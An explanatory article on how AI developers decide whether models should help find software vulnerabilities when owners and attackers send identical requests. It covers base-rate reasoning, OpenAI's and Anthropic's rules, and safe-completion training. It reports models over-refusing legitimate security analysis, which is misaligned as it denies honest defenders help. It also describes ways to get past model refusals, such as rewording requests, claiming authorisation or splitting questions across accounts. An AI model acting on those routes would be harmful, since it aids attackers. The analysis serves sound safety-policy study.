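# How AI models should handle requests to find software vulnerabilities when honest and malicious users ask in the same words

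## Why a request to find vulnerabilities does not show who is asking

Large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can find security flaws in a program's source code. Programmers use this ability to repair their own software, and attackers can use it to break into someone else's. Security work involves many such dual-use requests, whose answers serve defence and attack equally well. They often come from unverified users, meaning that the model's developer has not checked who they are or whether they have authority over the code. The developer still has to decide how the model should respond.

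### Flaws and the people who look for them

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner did not intend. The possible damage ranges from access to private data to bodily injury, according to CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, the handbook of a Carnegie Mellon University centre that has coordinated the handling of such flaws since 1988. An exploit is code, or a series of steps, that uses a vulnerability. A proof of concept is a minimal exploit written to show that a vulnerability is real. A patch is an update that removes a vulnerability.

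*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 430 security tasks for testing AI models. It uses a 2016 flaw in PHP, a programming language common on web servers, to illustrate the differences between a security analysis, a proof of concept and an exploit. A security analysis of the flaw explains that one PHP function handles errors badly and can write data outside its allotted memory. A proof of concept makes PHP crash, which demonstrates the bug but gives an attacker little else. A public exploit for the same flaw lets whoever runs it control the server remotely.

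In practice, there is no clear line between a proof of concept and an exploit. Saebo and colleagues asked security experts to grade proofs of concept on a four-point scale, where the top grade meant that almost no work remained to turn the proof into an attack. They then told AI agents to build working exploits, with and without a proof of concept. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks when given a top-grade proof of concept, and on 15 of 27 without one. Proofs of concept became much more useful to an attacker between the second grade and the third. So someone who asks for "a proof of concept" may be asking for code that causes a harmless crash or for most of an attack.

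Many people look for vulnerabilities for good reasons. Companies audit their own code, and open-source maintainers audit the software they maintain. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how curl, a data-transfer tool with many billions of installations, relies on human review, AI code analysers and continuous fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input until something breaks. Penetration testers attack a client's systems under contract and report what they find. Bug bounty hunters search the software of organisations that pay for valid reports. curl paid bounties until 1 February 2026, when Stenberg ended them after a flood of AI-written reports about flaws that did not exist. Later AI-assisted reports were also numerous, but most were good.

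### How coordinated disclosure works

The usual way to report a flaw in another party's software is coordinated disclosure. The finder privately tells the vendor, meaning the company or project that maintains the software, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC if the vendor is hard to reach or many vendors share the problem. The vendor checks that the flaw is real, ranks it against other work and prepares a patch. Everyone involved keeps the flaw secret until the patch is ready, which is called an embargo. Then they publish, and the organisations that run the software install the patch. Installation can take a long time, and publication does not protect anyone who has not finished it.

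CERT/CC advises vendors to assume that anyone who takes the trouble to report a flaw probably means well. This is sensible, because an attacker has little reason to tell the people who can fix it. A model asked to find flaws does not have this evidence, because the request comes before any report, when honest users and attackers are still doing the same things.

AI has also shortened the time that an embargo gives defenders. Madhavapeddy (2026), in *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, recounts publishing a proposed fix for a web library and seeing probes for that exact bug in his server logs within minutes. His own AI agents could find the exploit from a rough idea of the bug. In November 2026 Anthropic cut its standard disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for high- and critical-severity flaws and to 45 for the rest (Anthropic, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*,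 2026). Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for flaws that AI finds, which lets maintainers decide who learns of them first.

### One sentence, two possible senders

Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) give the example request "Scan this private Python codebase for potential OWASP Top 10 security vulnerabilities" in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. (The OWASP Top 10 is a widely used list of serious risks in web applications.) They point out that the request could be a legitimate test or the first step of a breach. An owner checking the code before a release and a thief who had copied it could both type this exact request and attach the same files.

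If a thief and the code's owner send the same request, a policy based only on the text has to treat them alike. It can help both or refuse both, and even if it helps at random half the time, it will help the thief as often as the owner. Reading the request more carefully will not fix this, because the text does not establish whether the sender has any right to the code. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (Kim, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a study of real questions people ask chatbots about security, reports the same difficulty in borderline cases, where attackers' and defenders' questions look alike on the surface.

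A user can claim to own the code, but an attacker can make the same claim just as easily. Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, conclude that AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks, cannot reliably verify that a user has authorisation. To tell an owner from an attacker, a developer needs information from outside the request, such as a verified identity or the account's history.

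### What the developer can do with the request

Models and their developers can handle a request to find vulnerabilities in several ways. The model can help in full, or it can help in part, for example by explaining a flaw and how to fix it without providing a working exploit. An answer that gives as much help as the safety rules allow, instead of refusing, is called a safe completion. The developer can send the request to a less capable model, called a fallback. The model can refuse outright, or a safety classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, can block the exchange. The developer can also ask for proof of identity first and loosen the limits for people who provide it. This is called trusted access, and some programs divide it into access tiers with different entry conditions and permitted work.

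A refusal can come from the model itself or from a block by the provider. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) counts these separately because a single refusal rate would hide the difference. Among closed-weight models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, Saebo and colleagues attribute 99.5% of the refusals they recorded to filters and fallbacks rather than to the models themselves.

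Any of these policies can fail in two ways. Over-refusal is declining or blocking a legitimate user's request that the policy meant to allow. Under-refusal is giving help that the policy meant to withhold. It is easy to eliminate either error by allowing more of the other. For example, a model that refuses everything never under-refuses. The rate of one error therefore means little without the rate of the other.

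Saebo and colleagues measured how often ten models refused safe and risky requests, counting security analysis and the two lower grades of proof of concept as safe and everything else as risky. Five of the seven closed-weight models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. Some of these safe refusals result from where the researchers drew the line. All five models refused every proof of concept, including the 157 that experts had graded as lower-risk, and their developers may well have intended this. Requests for analysis alone are closer to requests to find vulnerabilities, and the models differed widely in how they handled them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused 5 of 430 such requests, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 refused roughly half.

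### When helping is better than refusing

Suppose that a share *p* of the people who send a given request are malicious. Let *B* be the benefit of helping one honest user, and *H* the harm that results from helping one malicious user. Helping everyone is worth (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH* per request on average, and refusing everyone is worth nothing. Helping is therefore better when

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*.

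If 1% of senders are malicious, *H* has to be more than 99 times *B* before refusing everyone comes out ahead.

*H* includes only the harm beyond what the attacker could have done with other tools, and those tools are now good. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, argues in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that language models match almost any security researcher and that attackers can run them as easily as maintainers can. Some of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them without the developer's filters. The three open-weight models that Saebo and colleagues tested each refused at most 10 of 1,290 requests, and they completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks on which the researchers could check success. An attacker whose request a closed-weight model refuses can use one of these instead.

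Attackers can download an open-weight model if they are refused, which lowers *H*, the harm added by helping them. It doesn't lower it to zero, because a stronger model may find flaws that a weaker one misses, or find them sooner. Honest users can download the same model, so *B*, the benefit of helping them, is only what they gain over their next-best tool. Anyone who argues that refusal is futile because attackers have alternatives must therefore accept that it also harms defenders less than it seems to.

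The same calculation applies to partial help. If a partial answer has benefit *b* and harm *h*, it beats a full answer when *p*(*H* − *h*) > (1 − *p*)(*B* − *b*), meaning the expected harm it avoids is greater than the expected benefit it gives up. Leaving out a working exploit often meets this condition, since an owner can usually repair a flaw without one. When the user asks only to find flaws, the model has less to leave out, because the owner and the attacker both want to know where the flaws are.

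### Why most blocks can fall on honest users

In a hypothetical example, a model receives 10,000 security requests, of which 1% are malicious, and a filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the honest ones. It therefore blocks 95 malicious requests and 495 honest ones. About 84% of the blocked requests are honest, even though the filter classifies 95% of each group correctly.

The result depends heavily on *p*. With the same invented filter and other malicious shares, the averages are:

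| Malicious share of 10,000 requests | Malicious requests blocked | Honest requests blocked | Share of blocks on honest users | Filter is worth having if *H* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5 | 499.5 | 98% | 53 × *B* |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 84% | 5.2 × *B* |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 32% | 0.5 × *B* |

Security engineers have known about this problem for decades. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) imagined a computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which are traces of a break-in. If a detector caught all 20 and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records, two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to start ignoring the alarms.

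The filter in the example can tell malicious requests from honest ones only because the 10,000 requests differ in wording or because it has information besides the text. The owner and the thief use the same words and provide no other information. Among requests with identical text, a filter that reads only text blocks the same fraction of honest and malicious users, whatever its overall accuracy.

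Blocking can still be justified. The last column of the table shows that, at a malicious share of 1%, the filter does more good than harm once *H* is more than about five times *B*, even though five of every six people it blocks are honest. *H* is an average, so a few extremely harmful cases can raise it a great deal. Linder and colleagues note that a small fraction of cyberattacks causes a disproportionate share of the total harm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99 of 100 malicious requests each do added harm equal to *B*, and that the hundredth shuts down a hospital network and does 100,000 times as much. The average *H* is then about 1,000 times *B*, which is enough to justify the filter, and even refusing everyone if no filter were available.

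### Why nobody knows the three numbers

The malicious share, *p*, is hard to observe because attackers do not identify themselves. Kim and colleagues classed 31 of 450 real security and privacy prompts, or 6.9%, as harmful or offensive. This figure should not be used as *p*, because the researchers drew 50 prompts from each of nine topics regardless of how common the topic was, and had already removed conversations flagged as toxic. Their harmful group includes people trying to open a private browsing window on a work computer. It also covers only prompts that looked harmful, so it would miss a thief who worded a scan request politely. The policy itself also changes *p*, because attackers move towards whichever service helps them.

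*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which covers the similar problem of detecting fraudulent calls, recommends reporting a detector's precision across a plausible range of base rates instead of at one assumed value. It adds that the tolerable number of false alarms depends on how disruptive the intervention is. A call back before a large bank transfer is much less disruptive than a blocked call. By the same reasoning, a developer can tolerate more false alarms if flagged users get a slightly weaker model than if they get no answer.

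*B* depends on what happens after the model replies, because finding a flaw helps no one unless someone repairs it. Stenberg finds that AI-assisted reports are easy to generate, but each takes hours to days to assess and few include a fix. A hundred more findings may be far more useful to a company with a team ready to handle them than to a maintainer who has no time to read them.

*H* is probably the hardest of the three to estimate. Rare disasters account for most of the average but may not occur in any given year, so a developer who estimates *H* from past incidents will usually get a number that is too low. Expert judgement is also unreliable. When Saebo and colleagues had three security researchers grade how close each proof of concept came to a usable attack, any two of them gave the same grade only 52.5% of the time. Those grades covered only how much work an attacker would have left,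 not how much damage the attack would do.

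## OpenAI's and Anthropic's written rules, and the training of GPT-5 to answer in part

OpenAI and Anthropic do not know *p*, *B* or *H* either, but their models still have to respond when asked to scan a codebase. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude describe at length how the companies' models should behave, including when a user's intent is unclear. OpenAI has also published a detailed account of how it trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, to give partial answers to dual-use requests.

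### OpenAI's rules for unclear intent

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) contains several rules relevant to code audits. They are "root" rules, which neither users nor the companies that build products on the model can switch off.

When information has both legitimate and harmful uses, OpenAI tells the model to give neutral facts "without detailed step-by-step instructions, calculations, or strategic insights" that could increase the risk of harm. This limit applies even when the user has a good reason for asking.

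Under OpenAI's rules, a model should refuse a user who indicates an illegal purpose, even if it would have given someone else the same information. In OpenAI's example, the model should answer a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, but refuse a user who wants help building the bomb and needs the volume to work out how much explosive to buy.

Under OpenAI's rules, when the intent is unclear and no other rule forbids an answer, the model should typically "assume best intentions" and help. It should never ask users to clarify their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In the bomb example, OpenAI counts it as a violation to ask whether the user plans to build one. This rule makes practical sense because a malicious user will give whichever answer gets help, so the question mostly delays honest people. Proof of identity is different because the company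 can check it outside the conversation.

Under these rules, a model should probably carry out a plain request to scan a codebase. The user has stated no illegal purpose, and a list of flaws and fixes is not a set of instructions for an attack. If the user then asks for a working exploit, the limit on detail applies, since few kinds of help are more detailed or easier to act on.

OpenAI also tells the model to assume that users have the right to provide the material they paste in. The assumption is part of a rule on transforming text, such as translating or summarising it, which OpenAI justifies by saying that transforming something the user already has adds little risk. This reasoning is weaker for audits, because a thief who has copied a company's code does not yet know where its flaws are, and an audit would reveal them. OpenAI leaves much of this misuse to measures outside the model, such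 as blocking requests and monitoring for unusual activity, because the model often lacks the context to judge.

OpenAI replaced the 2025 text on 29 October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version has five core values. One is minimising harm, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of foreseeable consequences. A new subsection explains how the model should use past conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want. This could help with requests to audit code, because someone who has spent weeks building a program with the model is more likely to own it than someone who pastes it in with no history.

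Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in practice. The company's red-line principles, which rule out using its models to create cyber weapons, are unchanged. The 2025 rules are therefore probably still a fair guide to what OpenAI wants, though the wording may differ. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't help the model or the reader with hard cases. A scan request from a stranger is one such case.

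### Anthropic's exercise of imagining every sender

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI writes rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue.

When Claude cannot tell who is asking, Askell and colleagues suggest that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and choose the response policy that would be best for all of them. Claude can reasonably guess what sort of people ask for code audits, even when it cannot tell whether a particular sender is a thief.

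This amounts to comparing (1 − *p*)*B* with *pH* by judgement instead of measurement. It implies that Claude should refuse some requests even if nearly everyone who sends them is honest, because the rare misuse would be so damaging. Claude should also help with some requests that many senders would misuse, if the misuse would do little harm. The people who ask for a scan of a Python codebase probably include many programmers and students, some penetration testers and a few thieves. A list of flaws with fixes seems a good response for this group, unless the thieves would do enormous damage with it.

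Under the constitution, Claude also gives some weight to context it cannot verify. A user who claims to maintain the code may be lying, but the claim is still evidence of honest intent to the extent that honest users make it more often than malicious ones. Suppose that 1% of senders are malicious, and that half of the honest senders claim to maintain the code but only a quarter of the malicious ones do. Among people who make the claim, the malicious share is then about 0.5%. If attackers learn that the claim works and start making it as often as honest users, the share returns to 1% and the claim is no longer evidence. An admission of bad intent is much stronger evidence, because honest users have no reason to make one.

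The two companies' rules give similar guidance on a plain scan request, but they could differ when a user asks for a proof of concept. OpenAI's 2025 rule limits how much detail the model gives, whoever is asking, while Anthropic's exercise could favour providing a harmless crash test if nearly everyone who asks for one is a maintainer.

Either document's effect is difficult to see in refusal rates. Nearly all the refusals that Saebo and colleagues recorded from closed-weight models came from filters and fallbacks, and Anthropic's constitution guides only the model. Claude Opus 5.5 refused roughly half of their analysis requests. That rate is hard to reconcile with the constitution's policy of choosing what is best for everyone who asks, but it may reflect the filters and fallbacks more than the model's own decisions.

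### From a document to a habit

Models have to be trained to follow written rules. Anthropic uses Constitutional AI, in which the model critiques and revises its own answers during training according to the constitution's principles (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the relevant written policy before it answers. OpenAI published this method in 2024 and applied it to its o1 and o3 models.

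Neither method guarantees compliance. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (March 2026) presents a set of tests to measure how closely OpenAI's models follow the spec.

In deliberative alignment, OpenAI first gives a reasoning model a user's prompt together with the safety policy for that type of request, and tells it to consult the policy. The model writes out its reasoning, known as a chain of thought, and then an answer. A second model, which also has the policy, judges the answers and discards the unsafe examples. OpenAI then removes the policy from the remaining prompts and trains a new model to produce the same reasoning and answers, so that it learns to apply the policy without being shown it. Reinforcement learning,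 in which the model tries out answers and receives a score for each, then refines the behaviour.

In the first step, the model was originally instructed to decide whether to comply or refuse, and then answer accordingly. This works well enough for openly malicious requests but poorly for dual-use requests.

### Why a yes-or-no decision fails

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) uses two prompts about igniting pyrotechnic material from a distance to illustrate the problem. Both ask for the same technical specifications, but one reads like an engineering exercise and the other begins by asking how to light the material. OpenAI's o3, which had been trained to comply or refuse, answered the first in full and refused the second. Its decision depended on the intent the wording suggested, although the information would have been equally dangerous either way.

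The same could easily happen with code. "Check this login page for flaws" and "find a way past this login page" may require the same analysis. If a model helps with the first request and refuses the second, attackers can get help by using the first wording, and the model will refuse honest users who write bluntly, as penetration testers often do.

A strict refusal policy blocks legitimate work, while a lenient one allows a full answer to any request that looks innocent. Yuan and colleagues therefore score the safety of the model's answers during training instead of classifying prompts as safe or unsafe.

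### How OpenAI trained GPT-5 to answer in part

Yuan and colleagues kept the first stage of deliberative alignment but replaced the choice between complying and refusing with three kinds of response. The model answers directly when a request is harmless. When the content is restricted but not entirely forbidden, it gives a safe completion, with general guidance but no operational detail. When it cannot safely answer even in part, it declines, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

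OpenAI also rewrote its policy on illegal activity. The test used to be whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, taking into account factors such as procedural guidance and troubleshooting. The model can now answer a question about car thieves' most effective methods with a broad overview of well-known techniques. It should still politely refuse a user who announces a plan to do harm, even if the information is general enough to give anyone else.

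The larger change came in reinforcement learning. For each answer, one model gives a safety score *s* between 0 and 1. An answer that fully complies with the policy scores 1, a severe violation scores 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. Another model gives a helpfulness score *h*, also between 0 and 1. An answer can earn a high *h* by doing the task or by serving the user's goals in another way, for example with a safe alternative or a well-explained refusal. The reward is the product of the two scores:

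*r* = *h* × *s*.

Suppose that a user asks for an audit and a working exploit. With invented scores, four possible answers might earn these rewards:

| Answer | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw, fix and working exploit | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Flaw, fix and a proof of concept that crashes the program | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Flaw, severity and fix | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

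The partial answer gets the highest reward. OpenAI multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores, so the exploit gets zero however useful it is, because it breaks the policy completely. If OpenAI had added the scores instead, the exploit would have got 1.0, nearly as much as the refusal's 1.1. Multiplying also discourages refusing everything, since an unhelpful answer gets a low reward even when it is perfectly safe.

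The result depends on how the policy treats the proof of concept. If the answer with a proof of concept had a safety score of 0.8 instead of 0.6, its reward would be 0.72, higher than that of the answer without one. The method trains a model to be as helpful as the policy allows. The formula has no separate term for the share of malicious senders, so the people who write the policy have to take that share into account when they decide which answers are violations.

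### What OpenAI measured

Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons. In the controlled one, they trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training: one learned to refuse and the other learned safe completion. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. This second comparison is more realistic because both are production models, but they differ in many ways besides safety training, so it is weaker evidence of what caused any difference.

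The test set contained about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, and each model answered every prompt four times. About two thirds of the prompts concerned illegal activity, a category that includes cybersecurity. An AI grader classified each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious from its text alone. AI graders also judged whether each answer broke OpenAI's policy, and rated the helpfulness of those that did not on a scale from 1 to 4.

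In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety about the same for benign and malicious ones. Helpfulness rose slightly for benign and dual-use prompts, and by more than one point for malicious ones. The production models differed more, with GPT-5 Thinking giving safe answers more often than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was also more helpful.

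The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts overstates the improvement. The grading scale gives a flat refusal the lowest score and gives a 2 to an answer that offers no direct help but explains the risks, so a model can gain a point by adding safety advice to a refusal, without doing any more of what the user asked. The small gain on dual-use prompts is more relevant to honest programmers.

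Yuan and colleagues also asked people to compare the models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. Three to five reviewers judged each pair without knowing which model wrote which answer. They used their own sense of what was safe and did not see OpenAI's policy.

| Comparison | Training | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Refusal | 87% | 30% |
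| Controlled | Safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| Production (o3) | Refusal | 85% | 32% |
| Production (GPT-5 Thinking) | Safe completion | 90% | 56% |

These results are the study's best evidence that partial answers are an improvement, because the reviewers did not apply the policy OpenAI used in training. The advantage in helpfulness is large. The safety gain in the controlled comparison is only three points, although safe-completion training also cut the share of clearly unsafe answers by a third.

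The new models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. The clearest evidence comes from 620 prompts related to biological risks. Of the o3 answers that graders marked unsafe, 42.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 14.7% for GPT-5 Thinking. In the controlled comparison on the same topic, the two kinds of training produced equally safe answers, and those from safe completion scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

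Yuan and colleagues report no separate results for cybersecurity, so their results don't show how well the method works for code audits. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal model on malicious prompts about illegal activity, the category that includes cybercrime. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were probably minor. The AI graders also measured safety as compliance with OpenAI's policy, so if the policy allows a model to point out a flaw, an answer that points it out to a thief counts as safe.

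Graders also scored only the last answer in each conversation. An attacker can ask several questions, and partial answers that are each acceptable may add up to most of an exploit. To prevent this, a model would have to keep track of what it had already revealed, and it could not do so if the attacker spread the questions over many accounts.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. For someone who needs an audit, this is probably less useful than a safe completion, because an alternative to finding the flaw does not repair the code.

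### What a partial answer to a code audit looks like

Suppose a user pastes in the code of a small online shop and asks for its security flaws. The search page inserts whatever visitors type directly into a database query. A partial answer could name the file and function and explain that a visitor could run their own commands on the database. It could rate the flaw as severe because those commands might expose other customers' records. It could also supply corrected code that keeps the visitor's text separate from the query. It would leave out the input that extracts the records.

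An honest owner can repair the shop with this answer, which leaves out only the part the owner is least likely to need. The model does not have to guess who is asking. Attackers also gain less from rewording the request, because a working exploit is equally dangerous however the request was worded.

OpenAI's more recent models seem to switch from answering to refusing at roughly this point. GPT-6 Astra refused almost no requests for analysis in Saebo and colleagues' tests. The standard version of GPT-5.6 completed 1.5% of requests on an internal OpenAI benchmark of more offensive work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing authentication, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026). Filters can produce the same pattern, so these results do not show that safe-completion training is responsible.

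### How much the missing exploit protects anyone

The main objection is that the location of a flaw may be most of what an attacker needs. Yuan and colleagues' case study was in biology, where the danger depends heavily on how detailed and actionable an answer is, so a general answer can be much safer than a full one. But an attacker who learns which page of the shop has the flaw needs little further help, because this type of flaw is well understood and free tools can exploit it. The corrected code also reveals the flaw, since anyone can compare it with the original. Leaving out the exploit protects more when the flaw is a complicated memory error, because turning its location into a reliable attack can take much more skill.

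AI is also making the missing step easier, as Madhavapeddy found with his own agents. In Saebo and colleagues' tests, withholding a top-grade proof of concept from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have cut its successes from 26 of 27 tasks to 15, but an attacker with an open-weight model could still finish more than half.

Leaving out details can also make work harder for defenders, who may need a proof of concept to confirm that a flaw is real. AI models sometimes report flaws that don't exist, as curl's maintainers have found. A test that crashes the program can quickly confirm the flaw. It also lets the owner check that a patch works, because the crash should disappear. If the model leaves out the test, someone else has to do this work and may not have time for it.

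By the inequality in the previous section, whether a partial answer is the best choice depends on how much benefit honest users lose when the model withholds the proof of concept. Suppose that 1% of senders are malicious, and that harm is proportional to the success rate in the DeepSeek tests, so that a partial answer does 15/26, or about 58%, of the harm of a full one. If honest users lose only 10% of the benefit, a partial answer is best when *H* is between about 23 and 154 times *B*. Below this range it is better to answer in full, and above it to refuse. If honest users lose 40% of the benefit, the range shrinks to between about 94 and 103 times *B*, so either a full answer or a refusal would almost always be better than partial help.

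The 10% and 40% figures are invented, and the real loss surely varies. An owner with an obvious flaw and a simple fix may lose nothing, while a maintainer with fifty doubtful reports about a complicated program may lose most of the value. A sensible policy would withhold working exploits more readily than minimal crash tests, which help defenders more and attackers less. But the three experts who graded proofs of concept for Saebo and colleagues often disagreed about how close one came to an attack, so a model will sometimes misjudge this too.

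If the model can run code, it could test the flaw in an isolated environment. It could then tell the user that the program crashed, without sharing the input that caused the crash, and repeat the test after the user applied a patch. The user would have to trust the model's report, and a maintainer who received it second-hand might reasonably want to see the evidence. Testing would remove many false findings at little extra risk, but it would not stop an attacker who only wanted to know where to look.

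## Irregular's proposal to judge a request by its technical content

OpenAI's training for partial answers depends on a written policy that defines which answers are violations. In February 2026, Linder and colleagues proposed a way to design such a policy for cybersecurity. They developed it at the security company Irregular, with partial funding from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. Experts rate each request on five scales, ignoring whatever the user says about the request's purpose. Each developer decides which combinations of ratings lead to a refusal.

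### Why the framework leaves out stated intent

Linder and colleagues asked three leading models to use a set of cloud credentials to collect files that seemed to contain passwords, then delete the activity logs. They gave each model two versions of the request, which differed only in the preamble. All three models refused the version whose preamble made a malicious purpose explicit and complied with the other. Irregular's *Same Request, Different Outcome* explains that stated intent is an unreliable guide when malicious users can hide their purpose.

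The refusals were sensible, since a model should not help someone who announces a theft. Complying was probably the worse mistake. Experts judged that answering the request would contribute meaningfully to an attack, with moderate risk, limited defensive benefit and few legitimate uses. A policy based on content could have led the models to refuse even if the user hadn't admitted to a theft. The three models also refused a request to collect users' posts from a website that blocks automated collection, which is arguably less harmful than stealing passwords and hiding the evidence.

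Newer models can also react strongly to a claimed purpose. Saebo and colleagues added four honest-sounding introductions, such as a claim to work on the software's security team, to 50 security tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash barely changed their behaviour, but one of the introductions reduced the share of safe requests that Claude Opus 5.5 helped with from 53.4% to 37.0%, and the share of risky requests that GPT-5.6 Terra refused from 54.5% to 20.8%. A claim of authorisation can help a developer sort requests, but it is not independent proof of the user's role, as *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) points out.

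### How the experts arrived at five dimensions

Cybersecurity experts wrote requests that they expected to be benign, dual-use or malicious. Some came from defenders' work, such as code review and incident response, and others from attackers' work, such as stealing data. The experts then rated the requests on a draft set of dimensions and looked for pairs of requests with identical ratings that a reasonable policy might treat differently. When they found such a counterexample, they added a dimension or redrew the boundary between two categories. They dropped dimensions that did not help, and stopped when they could find no more obvious counterexamples.

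Rating potential harm can distinguish requests that match on other dimensions. In one pair from the paper, the first request is for a script that checks a company's cloud account for common misconfigurations, and the second is for a scan of the company's storage that copies sensitive documents to another location. The experts rated both the same on four dimensions, but rated the potential harm of the first as low and of the second as high.

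This is a good way to find missing distinctions, though only those the experts can think of. Linder and colleagues give no figures for the size of the corpus or how often the experts agreed. They describe the result as a synthesis of expert judgement, not an objective measurement.

### The five dimensions and their categories

| Dimension | What the experts estimate | Categories, from lowest to highest |
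|---|---|---|
| Offensive Action Contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out if it complied fully | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full automation |
| Offensive Risk | The expected harm if the user intends to attack | Negligible or none; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical Complexity | The security expertise that a correct answer demonstrates | Technical non-expert; cybersecurity apprentice; cybersecurity practitioner; cybersecurity expert |
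| Defensive Benefit | How much the answer could improve the security of the user or their organisation | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected Frequency for Legitimate Users | How often honest users send this request or one very like it | Extremely rare or no legitimate use; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

Offensive Action Contribution depends on how much work the attacker would have left, not just on the number of steps. A minimal contribution provides basic information or tools. A meaningful one does the main technical work but leaves the attacker more to do, and near-full automation leaves almost nothing. If an answer could serve several kinds of attack, the experts use the highest contribution it could reasonably make to any of them.

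The experts rate Offensive Risk by how far the harm could spread, how quickly it would arrive, whether anyone could reverse it and how likely defenders are to notice it in time. Low risk means limited losses for small groups. Medium risk includes serious data breaches that take months to recover from, and high risk includes damage across an industry. The top category covers loss of life and the collapse of essential services. The paper's example is a change to a hospital's backup power system that delays emergency electricity.

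Technical Complexity rates the difficulty of the answer, not the experience of the person asking. An apprentice has roughly one to three years of experience, a practitioner three to ten, and an expert more than ten. A simple answer adds little to what an attacker could find with a search engine. A difficult one adds more, but it also lets inexperienced defenders do work that would otherwise need a specialist, so a high rating can count for or against helping.

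An answer has moderate Defensive Benefit if it addresses a narrow class of attacks, and significant benefit if it protects against several kinds of attack or greatly improves detection. Essential benefit requires a comprehensive improvement, such as configuring an organisation's firewalls, monitoring and device protection together. Simulated attacks can also have defensive benefit because defenders use them to test their systems.

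Expected Frequency indicates how many honest users a refusal would affect. Linder and colleagues judge that requests to scan a private Python codebase and propose fixes are quite common. They treat rarity as at most a weak sign of malice, because plenty of legitimate maintenance is rare too.

### Harm from one answer, benefit from many

Linder and colleagues estimate offensive usefulness for a single answer but defensive value across all users. They do this because, in their view, many honest users each gain a little from a model, while a few capable attackers cause most of the harm.

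To estimate offensive usefulness, a developer lists the attacks that an answer could plausibly support. For each attack, the calculation amounts to

added harm = Δ*q* × *R*,

where Δ*q* is the increase in the attacker's chance of success and *R* is the harm if the attack succeeds. Offensive Action Contribution and Technical Complexity together indicate Δ*q*, and Offensive Risk indicates *R*. The developer can then average the results or use the worst one.

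This choice can matter more than any of the ratings. Suppose an answer could support ten attacks, nine with an added harm of 1 and one with an added harm of 1,000. The average is about 101, but the worst case is 1,000. A developer who always used the worst case would find most code audits dangerous, because any code might turn out to run something vital.

The developer estimates defensive value by combining Defensive Benefit with Expected Frequency, and can use Technical Complexity to account for what defenders could have done without the model.

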